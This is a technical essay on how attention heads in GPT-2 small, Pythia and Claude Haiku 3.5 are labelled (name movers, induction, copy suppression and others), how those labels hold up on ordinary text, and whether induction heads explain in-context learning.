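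A further round of patching, into the S-inhibition heads' keys, identified heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 in the table. Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. From the second "John", 5.8 attends more to "went" than to any other token except the start token, but its attention weight on "went" is below 0.1.

### Backup heads and the edge of the circuit

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had identified by replacing each head's output with its average over three-name sentences built from the same template. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They then repeated the path patching with the three heads removed, chose the eight unlabelled heads with the largest direct effect, using a 2% threshold they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name-mover heads.

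Before the removal, these eight heads had little in common. Four behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. The last two copied "John", the wrong answer, one from its first mention and the other from its second. "Backup name mover" describes what a head does in a model that is missing three other heads, so someone surveying the intact model would not have grouped these eight together.

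Removing the name movers also makes head 10.7's effect on the logit difference positive, so even the sign of a head's effect can depend on which other heads are present. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that GPT-2 developed the backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

They then tested whether the 26 heads together account for the task. When they replaced the output of each head outside this group with its average, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the original performance. A reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, so performance alone would favor the smaller circuit.

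If a circuit is complete, deleting some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole model. The 26-head circuit passed this test for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but the 13-head circuit did not. However, a search that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap between circuit and model found sets on which both circuits failed badly. For the 26-head circuit, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the entire logit difference. The seven classes evidently leave out some of what the model uses for this task.

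Another check tested whether each head is necessary by looking for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. Every head passed, but the criterion was the size of the change in either direction. With 9.9 and 10.0 removed, also removing 9.6 raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. From that result alone, 9.6 would seem to slightly hinder the task, although it is one of the three name movers.

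The labels also rely on the subject being the only repeated name. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice before the blank. The model then wrongly predicted "John" over "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about "John" instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%. With both names repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". "Inhibits repeated names" probably describes them better than "inhibits the subject", but both descriptions refer to the same name in the original templates.

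### The same heads on random tokens

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how far these labels agree with the standard attention scores. They gave GPT-2 small 128 sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once, and ranked all 144 heads for each type. These are the ten heads with the highest induction scores:

| Head | Induction score | Label from the name task |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.936 | None |
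| 5.5 | 0.927 | Induction |
| 6.9 | 0.925 | Induction |
| 7.10 | 0.914 | None |
| 7.2 | 0.849 | None |
| 10.1 | 0.474 | Backup name-mover |
| 9.9 | 0.458 | Name-mover |
| 9.6 | 0.437 | Name-mover |
| 5.0 | 0.425 | None |
| 10.7 | 0.367 | Negative name-mover |

The highest-scoring head, 5.1, is not in the circuit. The fuzzy heads 5.8 and 5.9, which are in the circuit, are missing from the list, but two of the three name movers are on it. These two could also pass a test of copying, since most of the name movers raise the logit of the correct next token on repeated random tokens. A cutoff of 0.3, which some studies use, would admit all ten heads, while a cutoff of 0.5 would admit five, only two of which were induction heads in the name task.

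Yamagiwa and colleagues wanted one label per head. They gave the induction label to any head in the top ten that didn't already have a label, which added 5.0, 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10. They also dropped 5.8 and 5.9. As a result, 5.0 counts as an induction head with a score of 0.425, while 9.9 remains a name mover despite its higher score of 0.458. They acknowledge that many heads have several functions and give 10.7 as an example.

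The same conflict is sharper for the duplicate-token heads. Head 0.5 had the highest score for attention to an earlier copy of the current token (0.703), followed by 3.0 (0.660) and 0.1 (0.133). Head 0.10 was not in the top ten, so Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced it with 0.5, although path patching had identified 0.10 and not 0.5. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that 0.10 fails the random-token test, and they examined its attention on ordinary web text to find out why. It usually attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier copy. Names are only a small fraction of random tokens, so this behavior has little effect on a score averaged over all of them.

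Head 0.1 keeps its label but barely fits the description. Averaged over the whole sequence, it puts 0.918 of its attention on the current token. That average can't exceed 1 in the first half, so it must be at least 0.836 in the second half, where every token has an earlier copy.

The choice of tokens may matter as well. Wang and colleagues sampled from GPT-2's full vocabulary and found that 4.11 and 2.2 had the two highest previous-token scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues sampled from the first 20,000 entries, which tend to be more common. They also found 4.11 far ahead, with a score of 0.988, but 2.2 was fourth with 0.485, behind 3.7 and 6.8.

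The task-based lists also changed between versions. The 2023 version of the study, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used, adds a third previous-token head, 2.9, and lists 11.3 instead of 9.0 among the backups. Of the 36 heads in the answer key, 24 keep a label from the name task, and the other 12 got theirs from attention scores on random tokens. A good score against this key therefore partly reflects a measure's ability to find heads with strong attention patterns.

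### Looking for the roles in the weights

Most of the classes came with no test of the weights, but Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) supplied some evidence from the weights in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They split each weight matrix into many simple pieces, each of which detects one direction in its input and, when active, writes one direction to its output. There are infinitely many such splits, so they trained each piece to switch on together with one feature of the model's activations, such as the presence of a name. For GPT-2 small, this produced 6,144 pieces for each of 72 matrices.

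Head 5.5, an induction head, has a query piece that is active on names and a key piece that is active on tokens following names. Removing both pieces from the weights suppressed the head's induction attention. One of the head's output pieces responds to induction, which Cao and colleagues checked with a separate probe. They also found an output piece associated with repeated names and tokens in head 3.0, a duplicate-token head.

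The score for a link between an earlier piece and a later one is how strongly the earlier piece writes when the later one is active, averaged over a body of text, multiplied by how well the direction it writes matches the direction the later one reads. The output pieces in 3.0 and 5.5 were among the strongest contributors to two value pieces in the S-inhibition head 8.6. Both value pieces respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly when the name has occurred before. Path patching, a quite different method, had found the same links from 3.0 and 5.5 to the values of the S-inhibition heads.

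The results for the keys are harder to reconcile. Cao and colleagues found that 3.0 and 5.5 also feed into a piece of 8.6's key weights. Removing that piece and a matching piece of the query weights suppressed the head's attention to the second "John". Path patching had shown that 3.0 also affects the S-inhibition heads' keys, but in the direction that hurts the task. These results could both be true, because the patching covered everything 3.0 sends to the keys of four heads, while the weight edit removed one pair of pieces in one head.

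Other weight-based evidence supports the last link in the chain. Cao and colleagues traced output pieces of 8.6 to query pieces in the name movers and negative name movers. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the Projection Kernel without running the model on any text, and found high scores for the links from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of 9.6 and the backups 10.1 and 10.6.

These findings mostly confirm known roles, since Cao and colleagues examined heads whose jobs they already knew. The pieces are also less specific than the roles. In head 5.5, the key piece marks a token following *a name*, while the task requires the token following "John". Something else must make the head choose "went", which follows "John", over "and", which follows "Mary". Cao and colleagues note this limit and say they only partly understand several other pieces that behave alike.

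### Other models and earlier training

A role found in one model may not exist in another. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small number of heads that directly affected the logits on the name task. Not all of these heads attended to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than name moving.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using labels for the name task from an earlier study of multilingual models. The Projection Kernel was again the best of their five measures, on average, at picking out the labelled heads. Its areas under the precision–recall curve were 0.268 and 0.251, compared with 0.141 and 0.190 for the composition score. So heads with these labels connect to other heads unusually strongly in three model families. The averages don't show whether these connections run between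 the same classes as in GPT-2 small.

Roles can also change within a single model as it trains. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the name task through the training of Pythia models, whose developers released 154 checkpoints for each size. Early in training, the models go through a period of preferring the repeated name. At its worst point, step 2,000, Pythia-160M chose the right name over the wrong one only 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its general text prediction improved throughout, with the loss falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine further training runs at this size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all had the same dip.

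The change happens at the second mention of the name. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream there, in a few middle layers, with random vectors of the same length. This improved the average logit difference from −0.753 to 0.167 at the low point, but lowered it from 3.790 to −0.336 in the fully trained model. Random replacements at the first mention, the other name and a control position had effects with the same sign at the low point as in the fully trained model.

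To find the heads responsible, they selected heads whose replacement shifted the model toward the right name on one set of prompts, then tested those heads on prompts with other names and templates. They replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over prompts in which no name repeated. The logit difference rose by 0.804 in Pythia-160M, 0.285 in the 410-million-parameter model and 0.381 in the 1-billion-parameter model. The rise in the smallest model was about as large as that model's whole preference for the wrong name.

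To test whether the heads were copying, Dahiya and Blondin changed only their value vectors at the first mention of the repeated name, substituting values from a sentence with the other name there. In all three models, the heads' contribution shifted toward the substituted name. This test uses the heads' actual attention on the prompt and measures whether their effect changes with the name, whereas the copy score is computed by assuming perfect attention and checking whether the name is among the top logits.

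By that test these are copying heads, but they hurt performance early in training. The name movers of GPT-2 small also copy what they attend to, and this helps only because the S-inhibition heads steer their attention away from "John". Whether copying names helps depends on the rest of the model, so two heads with the same behavior can have opposite roles.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute part of the recovery to a head that lowers the logit of the repeated name. They identified it in the fully trained model and traced it back through training. When Pythia-160M's performance was lowest, the head put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated name and had almost no direct effect on that name's logit. Both grew as performance recovered. At all three model sizes, transplanting only this head's final weights into the early model recovered between 35% and 68% of the total improvement in logit difference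 over training.

Pythia's suppressing head attends to a name and lowers its logit, as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small do. The negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the right answer, but the Pythia head attends to the repeated name, so lowering that name's logit helps the model choose the right one. A behavioral definition could put the heads from both models in one class, while a definition by their part in the task would separate them. Despite their name, S-inhibition heads work differently from both, affecting the wrong name's logit mainly by changing where other heads attend.

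## What labelled heads do on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 of GPT-2 small a negative name-mover because it lowers the logit of the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Such sentences are a tiny share of the text a language model reads, so the label doesn't describe what the head does on most text. Researchers have since studied this head and several others on broad samples of text. Some have one general function that explains the behavior they were named for. Others have several unrelated functions, or one that nobody has stated clearly.

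### Copy suppression in head 10.7

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. It concluded that the head's main role is "copy suppression", which takes three steps.

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favor "love".
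2. Head 10.7 reads this prediction from the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The name task fits this account. The name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. This hurts performance on the task only because "Mary" is the correct answer.

McDougall and colleagues first gathered behavioral evidence by replacing the head's output with its average and finding the 5% of positions where the head had the largest effect. These positions accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions: a token from the context was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, that token was one of the two the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

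For the OV circuit, they computed a lookup table like the ones Elhage and colleagues used for copying heads, with each embedding passed through the first MLP layer:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)\, W_{OV}\, W_U$$

Head 10.7 has strongly negative entries on the diagonal, where a copying head has large positive ones. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token's effect on its own logit is among the ten lowest of the roughly 50,000 entries in its row. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The table also predicts the head's behavior on real text. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.2% of cases.

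The QK table has a row for each token the model might be predicting and a column for each token the head might attend to:

$$W_U^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)^{\top}$$

Here the query is the direction that raises a token's logit, rather than the embedding of the current token. In 95.7% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so the head attends to whichever earlier token matches the model's current prediction.

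GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only matched identical tokens might produce a similar table. To check, McDougall and colleagues put the first MLP's output on the query side too. This made the diagonal stand out much less for head 10.7 but much more for head 3.0, a duplicate-token head. So unlike a duplicate-token head, head 10.7 attends to copies of the predicted token rather than the current one.

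Head 10.7 also has one of the ten highest prefix-matching scores in GPT-2 small because it attends to whatever the earlier induction heads predict. It ranked first among the model's heads both for suppression in the name task and for lowering the model's prediction of the correct next token on random sequences. McDougall and colleagues take this as a warning that a component can seem to use a task-specific algorithm when it is carrying out a more general one.

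### How much of the head the account explains

To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. At each position they kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there. From each of those tokens they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they are identical:

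$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head's direct output averaged away}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. The table shows how that figure changes with the test.

| What the test preserves | Measure | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The OV account only, with the head's attention intact | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| The QK account only, with the head's outputs intact | KL divergence | 95.2% |
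| Both | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both | Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token's direction alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and a scale and offset fitted for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

Most of the loss in the main test comes from the OV side, probably in part because the head also suppresses relatives of the token it attends to. In 42% of the cases with strong attention, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, as when the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison" most.

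The 95.2% for the QK side comes from a test that decides which tokens to keep but leaves the head's real attention weights on them. When the attention had to be computed from the predicted token's direction, the share fell to 25%. Something else in the query matters too, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. Their account therefore predicts which tokens the head will attend to much better than how strongly it will attend to them.

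The baseline for the main figure is also well above zero, because many other heads in layers 9 to 11 recovered more than half of their effect under similar tests, although head 10.7 recovered the most. The 45% reflects many positions where the head changes the loss in ways that copy suppression doesn't account for. Across ordinary text, the head's direct effect helps the prediction on average, but it hurts at almost as many positions as it helps.

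Even with these gaps, "copy suppression" is a better description than "negative name-mover". It applies to any repeated word, predicts when the head will help and when it will hurt, and specifies both circuits. It also partly explains why removing the three name movers barely lowered the logit difference in the name task. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so heads 10.7 and 11.10 stop pushing it down. These two heads account for 39% of the compensation. The backup name movers, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers aren't copying it.

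Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads reduce the model's overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect moved GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They caution that this change might be a side effect, and that the head might instead have formed to counteract indiscriminate copying by earlier layers. In GPT-2 medium, the same QK test identified two of the three heads that most hurt performance on the name task. Copy suppression is weaker in the Pythia models, where the full mechanism remains untested.

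### Induction scores and features in Claude Haiku 3.5

Head 10.7 was a favorable case, since most of its effect on the loss goes directly to the logits. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic. Their tool of the same name shows the passages where a head attends most strongly, plots every head on metrics the user chooses, and breaks individual attention weights into recognizable parts.

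One metric is an induction score computed on ordinary text. It averages the head's attention from the second A to the first B wherever the text repeats itself literally, as in A B … A B. The prefix-matching score does the same on repeated random tokens. Using ordinary text tests whether the head does induction on the inputs it normally receives, but a head could score partly by relying on training statistics, which random tokens prevent.

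To break down an attention weight, Luger and colleagues use "features", directions in the model's activations that a trained dictionary associates with something recognizable, such as "the current token is a newline". If the query position contains features $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and the key position contains features $d_b$ with strengths $g_b$, the attention score before scaling is roughly

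$$\sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\; d_a\, W_{QK}\, d_b^{\top}$$

Each term in the QK sum is the contribution of one pair of features. A similar sum for the OV circuit pairs features at the attended token with features in the output. For a literal induction head, the largest QK terms should pair "the current token is X" with "this token comes after X", for any token X.

### Fuzzy induction

The heads with high induction scores in the early layers of Haiku 3.5 mostly copy literally. In the middle layers, Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match more loosely. In a poem, one of these heads attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An exact match is impossible there because "gleam" hasn't appeared before.

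In the feature breakdown, the main query-side feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key-side feature was a newline after an "ee" sound. The looseness was entirely in the QK circuit, since the OV circuit mapped "the current token is a newline" to "say a newline", as a literal induction head's would.

Other heads match a word with its translation or its antonym, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it misses these matches. The poetry head also does some induction on exact repeats, attending from "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". It could therefore get a moderate score that understates how much induction it does. It would count as an ordinary induction head under a definition based on copying, but only partly under one based on matching identical tokens.

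### A head with three functions

Luger and colleagues next examined an early-layer head that earlier Anthropic work had labelled a line-width head. It attends from one newline to the previous one and, with help from heads that count characters, computes the width of the line. On a broad sample of text, the head also attended from the second half of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from the second piece of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1" in "1776".

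Tokens that look different can produce similar vectors inside a head, so the three behaviors might have been one function seen in three settings. To test this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens with the largest outputs, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The behaviors formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. Few of the examples the researchers browsed fell outside the three behaviors. The clusters make it fairly likely that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it performs several unrelated functions. They don't prove it, because the directions that separate the clusters might not affect the attention scores.

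Even this simple function was hard to describe completely. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, and the feature breakdown on individual examples suggested that the head handled all of them. But when Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. A definition based on the individual examples would therefore have been wrong for years such as 1990.

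### Answer selection and same-set suppression

The "answer selection" head was also named for a task. In multiple-choice questions, it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. None of the passages on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. They included a dialogue between two speakers and a sentiment classification prompt. The clustering test that separated the line-width head's functions found only one cluster for this head.

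The OV circuit always copied whatever the attended token held. The QK circuit paired a feature for content that the model had marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce such content. These features were entirely different in different passages, so this could be one function or many that follow the same template. Luger and colleagues therefore projected the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that landed nearby. They found features for relevant content in many other contexts. These features were nearly orthogonal to one another in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. For the line-width head, the features nearest to a year were all about years.

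Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad function, which is to help the model repeat earlier content by working out which item the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and the description is too loose to test, since it is hard to say what would count as an exception.

They got a clearer result for another middle-layer head, but only for part of what it does. The head's strongest attention involves places, people and teams, with no obvious pattern. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, although one of the five was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

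This happens because the head's query and key weights reverse the relationship between countries and their own cities. In the residual stream, the two had a positive similarity of 0.17. After subtracting the average, a country's query vector had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the key vectors of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities in other countries. Luger and colleagues call this "same-set suppression".

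On ordinary text, the same-set head's pattern was much less clean. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in the only mention of Ivory Coast, to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambia-related features at the "a", which the same-set head then read. This is K-composition, and it could not have been identified from the tokens alone.

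Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. Replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27, less than a third of the original, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention. Some of the head's other examples didn't involve places, and others linked places from the same region.

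### Comparing heads with their own averages

Luger and colleagues chose heads that a metric or an earlier study had identified. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small without deciding in advance which behavior to look for. They measured how far each head departs from its average behavior given only which tokens are present.

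1. Run the model on two million tokens of web text. For each pair of tokens *s* and *t*, record the average attention $W_{st}$ that *s* pays to *t* when *t* is in the context. Record also the average vector $\mu_t$ that the head would move from *t*.
2. For a new context, predict the head's attention by rescaling these averages so that they sum to 1 over the tokens present.
3. Multiply the predicted weights by the average vectors and add them up to get the predicted output.
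4. For each current token, average the real and predicted outputs over all its contexts and score the head by 1 minus their cosine similarity, after removing the offset that all tokens share.

For example, suppose a head's average attention from "in" is 0.3 to "France", 0.1 to "the" and 0.1 to "in" itself. If these were the only tokens in the context, the prediction would be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, regardless of their order. A head whose attention depends on word order or repeated phrases can therefore differ from the prediction.

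The table shows some of the twenty heads that departed most, with their induction scores on repeated random tokens.

| Head | Rank | Departure from average | Induction score | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.00 | Moves information about position |
| 5.2 | 6 | 0.344 | 0.00 | Unclear, possibly words of degree or limitation |
| 9.8 | 8 | 0.312 | 0.02 | Moves the topic of the document |
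| 5.5 | 9 | 0.288 | 0.93 | Induction |
| 9.9 | 11 | 0.262 | 0.45 | Name-mover and "letter mover" |
| 8.3 | 14 | 0.257 | 0.01 | Copies within lists and parallel phrases |
| 6.9 | 15 | 0.257 | 0.92 | Induction |
| 7.10 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.90 | Induction, outside the name-task circuit |
| 10.0 | 18 | 0.248 | 0.35 | Name-mover |

Eleven of the top twenty have induction scores of 0.02 or less. Researchers at Redwood Research had informally reported a similar result in GPT-2 small. They replaced the distant part of a head's input with text from another document and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads that depended heavily on distant context had low induction scores. An induction score can detect only one way of using context, so a head with a low score may still use context in other ways.

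Adler and colleagues found that the induction heads' departures from average on ordinary text, measured one position at a time, were in the bottom third of the network, because such text rarely contains the repetition these heads respond to. When a passage was followed by an exact copy, heads 5.1, 7.2, 7.10 and 6.9 had the largest increases of any heads, between 0.48 and 0.64. Head 5.1, which had the highest induction score in Yamagiwa and colleagues' tests, isn't among the top twenty on ordinary text.

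Previous-token and duplicate-token heads were near the bottom of the ranking. A previous-token head departs from the prediction in any single context, but its average over many contexts reflects which words tend to precede which, and the averages already contain that. Duplicate-token heads score low partly because the method adds up attention over all positions that hold the same token, so attending to an earlier copy counts the same as attending to the current token. A low rank therefore doesn't mean a head is unimportant, and heads of both kinds supply information that the induction heads and name movers use.

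The new labels are tentative. For heads without a known role, Adler and colleagues read the eight passages where each head departed most from its average. All eight for head 9.8 pointed to the document's topic, but eight extreme cases can't show what a head usually does. Head 6.2 could have been mislabelled a "month head" because its average output for the names of months departed unusually far from the prediction. But two other heads showed the effect more strongly, and in individual passages head 6.2 departed no more on months than on other words.

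The ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.999 between two halves of the corpus. However, it covers only the 1,000 most common tokens individually, which make up about two thirds of the text, and pools the rest. The pooled tokens include most names and rare words, which a model would often need to copy from the context.

### Whether the head is the right unit to name

Head 9.9 has two labels in the table because a separate study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms found that it moves letters. The labels could describe one copying function seen in two tasks, as with head 10.7, or two functions, as with the line-width head. Either way, a name taken from one task would be incomplete.

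A deeper worry is that heads and functions may not correspond one to one. Luger and colleagues distinguish polysemantic heads, which have several functions, from functions in superposition, which are spread over several heads, none of which carries them out alone. In an MLP, polysemanticity implies superposition. Each neuron writes in a single direction, so if a neuron has several meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell which one applies. A head writes in many directions, so it can put line widths in one and years in another, and later layers can separate them without using other heads. Luger and colleagues don't know whether their line-width head works like this or shares its functions with other heads.

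The evidence for superposition comes mostly from replacing attention layers with trained substitutes. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute called a multi-token transcoder on layers of an 18-layer model. Each of its 100,000 features detects something at one position, moves it using its own weighted mix of the real heads' attention patterns, and writes a single direction at the destination. The researchers then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head.

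The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original's accuracy. Its features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. Jermyn and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. A feature that can mix several heads has more freedom to fit the data, so some loss was to be expected, but this freedom alone doesn't explain why the single-head features were harder to interpret.

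Functions may also be spread over layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the model's clearest induction heads. An autoencoder trained on both layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same accuracy. They also found that features sharing an attention pattern formed groups whose sizes varied smoothly, with no gap separating copying from narrower functions. If heads either made a single narrow association or copied almost anything, there should be many small groups and a few large ones. They describe all of these results as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

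Researchers can also train sparse autoencoders on the combined output of an attention layer. The features are broadly interpretable and include ones for induction and succession. But the heads that contribute to a given feature vary from prompt to prompt, and identifying the feature does not explain why those heads attended where they did.

These methods are limited because each feature writes in only one direction. Induction has to be able to write any token, so the methods split it into many features, and Jermyn and colleagues did find several induction features with almost the same mix of heads. Naming features instead of heads would then replace one overly broad label with many overly narrow ones.

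Luger and colleagues propose looking for "attentional features", units that each perform one function and together reproduce what an attention layer does. They expect such a unit to resemble a head, perhaps with a different number of dimensions. The line-width head would become three attentional features, and the answer-selection head might be a single feature with many dimensions. A name like "induction head" would then apply to a feature, and one head could contain parts of several features.

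Nobody yet knows how to find these units. Luger and colleagues had no confirmed example, in a real language model, of a function that is obscure in each head but clear when several are viewed together. Jermyn and colleagues' results suggest that such functions are common, but they compared whole substitutes, so their results don't identify any particular function. Units with many dimensions would also be hard to interpret, even if a method isolated them correctly.

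Luger and colleagues suggest splitting one polysemantic head by hand as a first test. For the line-width head, this would mean finding weights for three separate heads, one each for newlines, split words and years, and checking that their outputs add up to the original head's output.

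## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

Differences in definition matter most in a dispute over in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to improve its predictions. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large language models. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that learning from examples in the prompt depends mainly on another type, function-vector heads. The two studies used different methods to measure in-context learning, choose heads and disable them.

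### Two measures of in-context learning

One measure is few-shot accuracy. A researcher puts several worked examples of a task in the prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals, and checks whether the model completes a new one. The other compares how well the model predicts tokens early and late in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues used

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the *t*-th token of a text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy.

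Olsson and colleagues chose Δ because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They picked the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrarily. By the 50th, the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token text. But Δ lumps together everything that makes later tokens easier to predict.

Because Δ is a difference between two losses, it can also rise when a model gets worse. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, so Δ is 0.4. If disabling a head raises the losses to 3.5 and 3.0, the model is worse at both positions, but Δ rises to 0.5. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased Δ. A head that lowers the loss equally at both positions adds nothing to Δ, however useful it is.

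After early training, Δ was about 0.4 nats in every model with more than one layer, from tiny models to one with 13 billion parameters. Few-shot ability varies greatly over that range, so Δ can't track it closely. The large models had lower losses throughout, but gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before the span that Δ measures.

### Six arguments and their grades

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models go beyond literal copying by matching a token to a similar one and predicting something similar to what followed it. They gave six arguments and graded each by model size. The table shows their grades for the weaker claim, that induction heads account for *some* in-context learning in large models.

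| Argument | Evidence | Grade for large models |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads formed in the same early window of training in which Δ rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats | Medium, correlational |
| Architecture | A change that made induction easier to learn produced the rise in one-layer models and moved it earlier in two-layer models | Weak, interventional |
| Removal | Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced Δ | No test |
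| Versatility | Some heads that pass the random-token tests also translate or match abstract patterns | Plausibility |
| Mechanism | The mechanism found in small models should help with later tokens and could extend to looser matches | Medium, mechanistic |
| Extrapolation | Large models resemble small ones on the measurements above | Analogy |

Olsson and colleagues illustrated the timing argument with the opening of Harry Potter. Over the critical window, a model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times in the passage. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", a mistake that a copying rule would produce. However, nearly all the models saw the same text in the same order, and the study had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model.

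For the architecture argument, they let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the previous position:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests a modified transformer in which each key is a mix of the current token's key and the previous token's key. Each head learns the weight of the mix, which lies between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B … A, the key at B can then carry information about A without a previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can do induction. One-layer models with this change show the rise in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. This shows that induction is enough to produce the rise in very small models, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in large ones.

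The versatility argument relies on three heads from the 13-billion-parameter model. One copied text literally, one followed translations between English, French and German, and one matched lines built on the same template, such as a month followed by an animal. The template-matching head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. All three heads scored at least 0.75 for prefix matching, but the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, which is measured from −1 to 1, so whether it counts as an induction head depends on the minimum copying score required.

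Olsson and colleagues also assessed the stronger claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning. They rated their evidence strong for small attention-only models, and medium for small models with MLPs and for large models. The evidence for large models was only correlational, because they had not removed heads from those models. They considered the claim better supported for the moment when Δ jumps than for the end of training, since a model's mechanisms could change while Δ stayed the same.

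### One name in two claims

The 2022 proposal makes claims about both how induction heads work and how much they matter. People often use "induction head" in two senses when they combine these claims to conclude that we know how large models learn in context. The premise that induction heads match the current token against information from a previous-token head refers to heads in small models whose weights researchers have analyzed. The premise that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models refers to heads that attend and copy in a certain way on repeated random tokens.

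The conclusion that induction heads explain in-context learning in large models follows only if the heads that pass the random-token test in those models also use the small-model mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues did not set out to show that they do. Redwood's causal scrubbing found that this mechanism is an incomplete explanation even in a two-layer model, so we have little reason to be confident that it explains a head in the middle of a 40-layer model.

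The random-token test makes this gap easy to miss. A head that does something more elaborate on ordinary text might do plain induction on random tokens because nothing else would help there. The translation head could be an example. Such a head might matter for in-context learning because of abilities the test doesn't measure.

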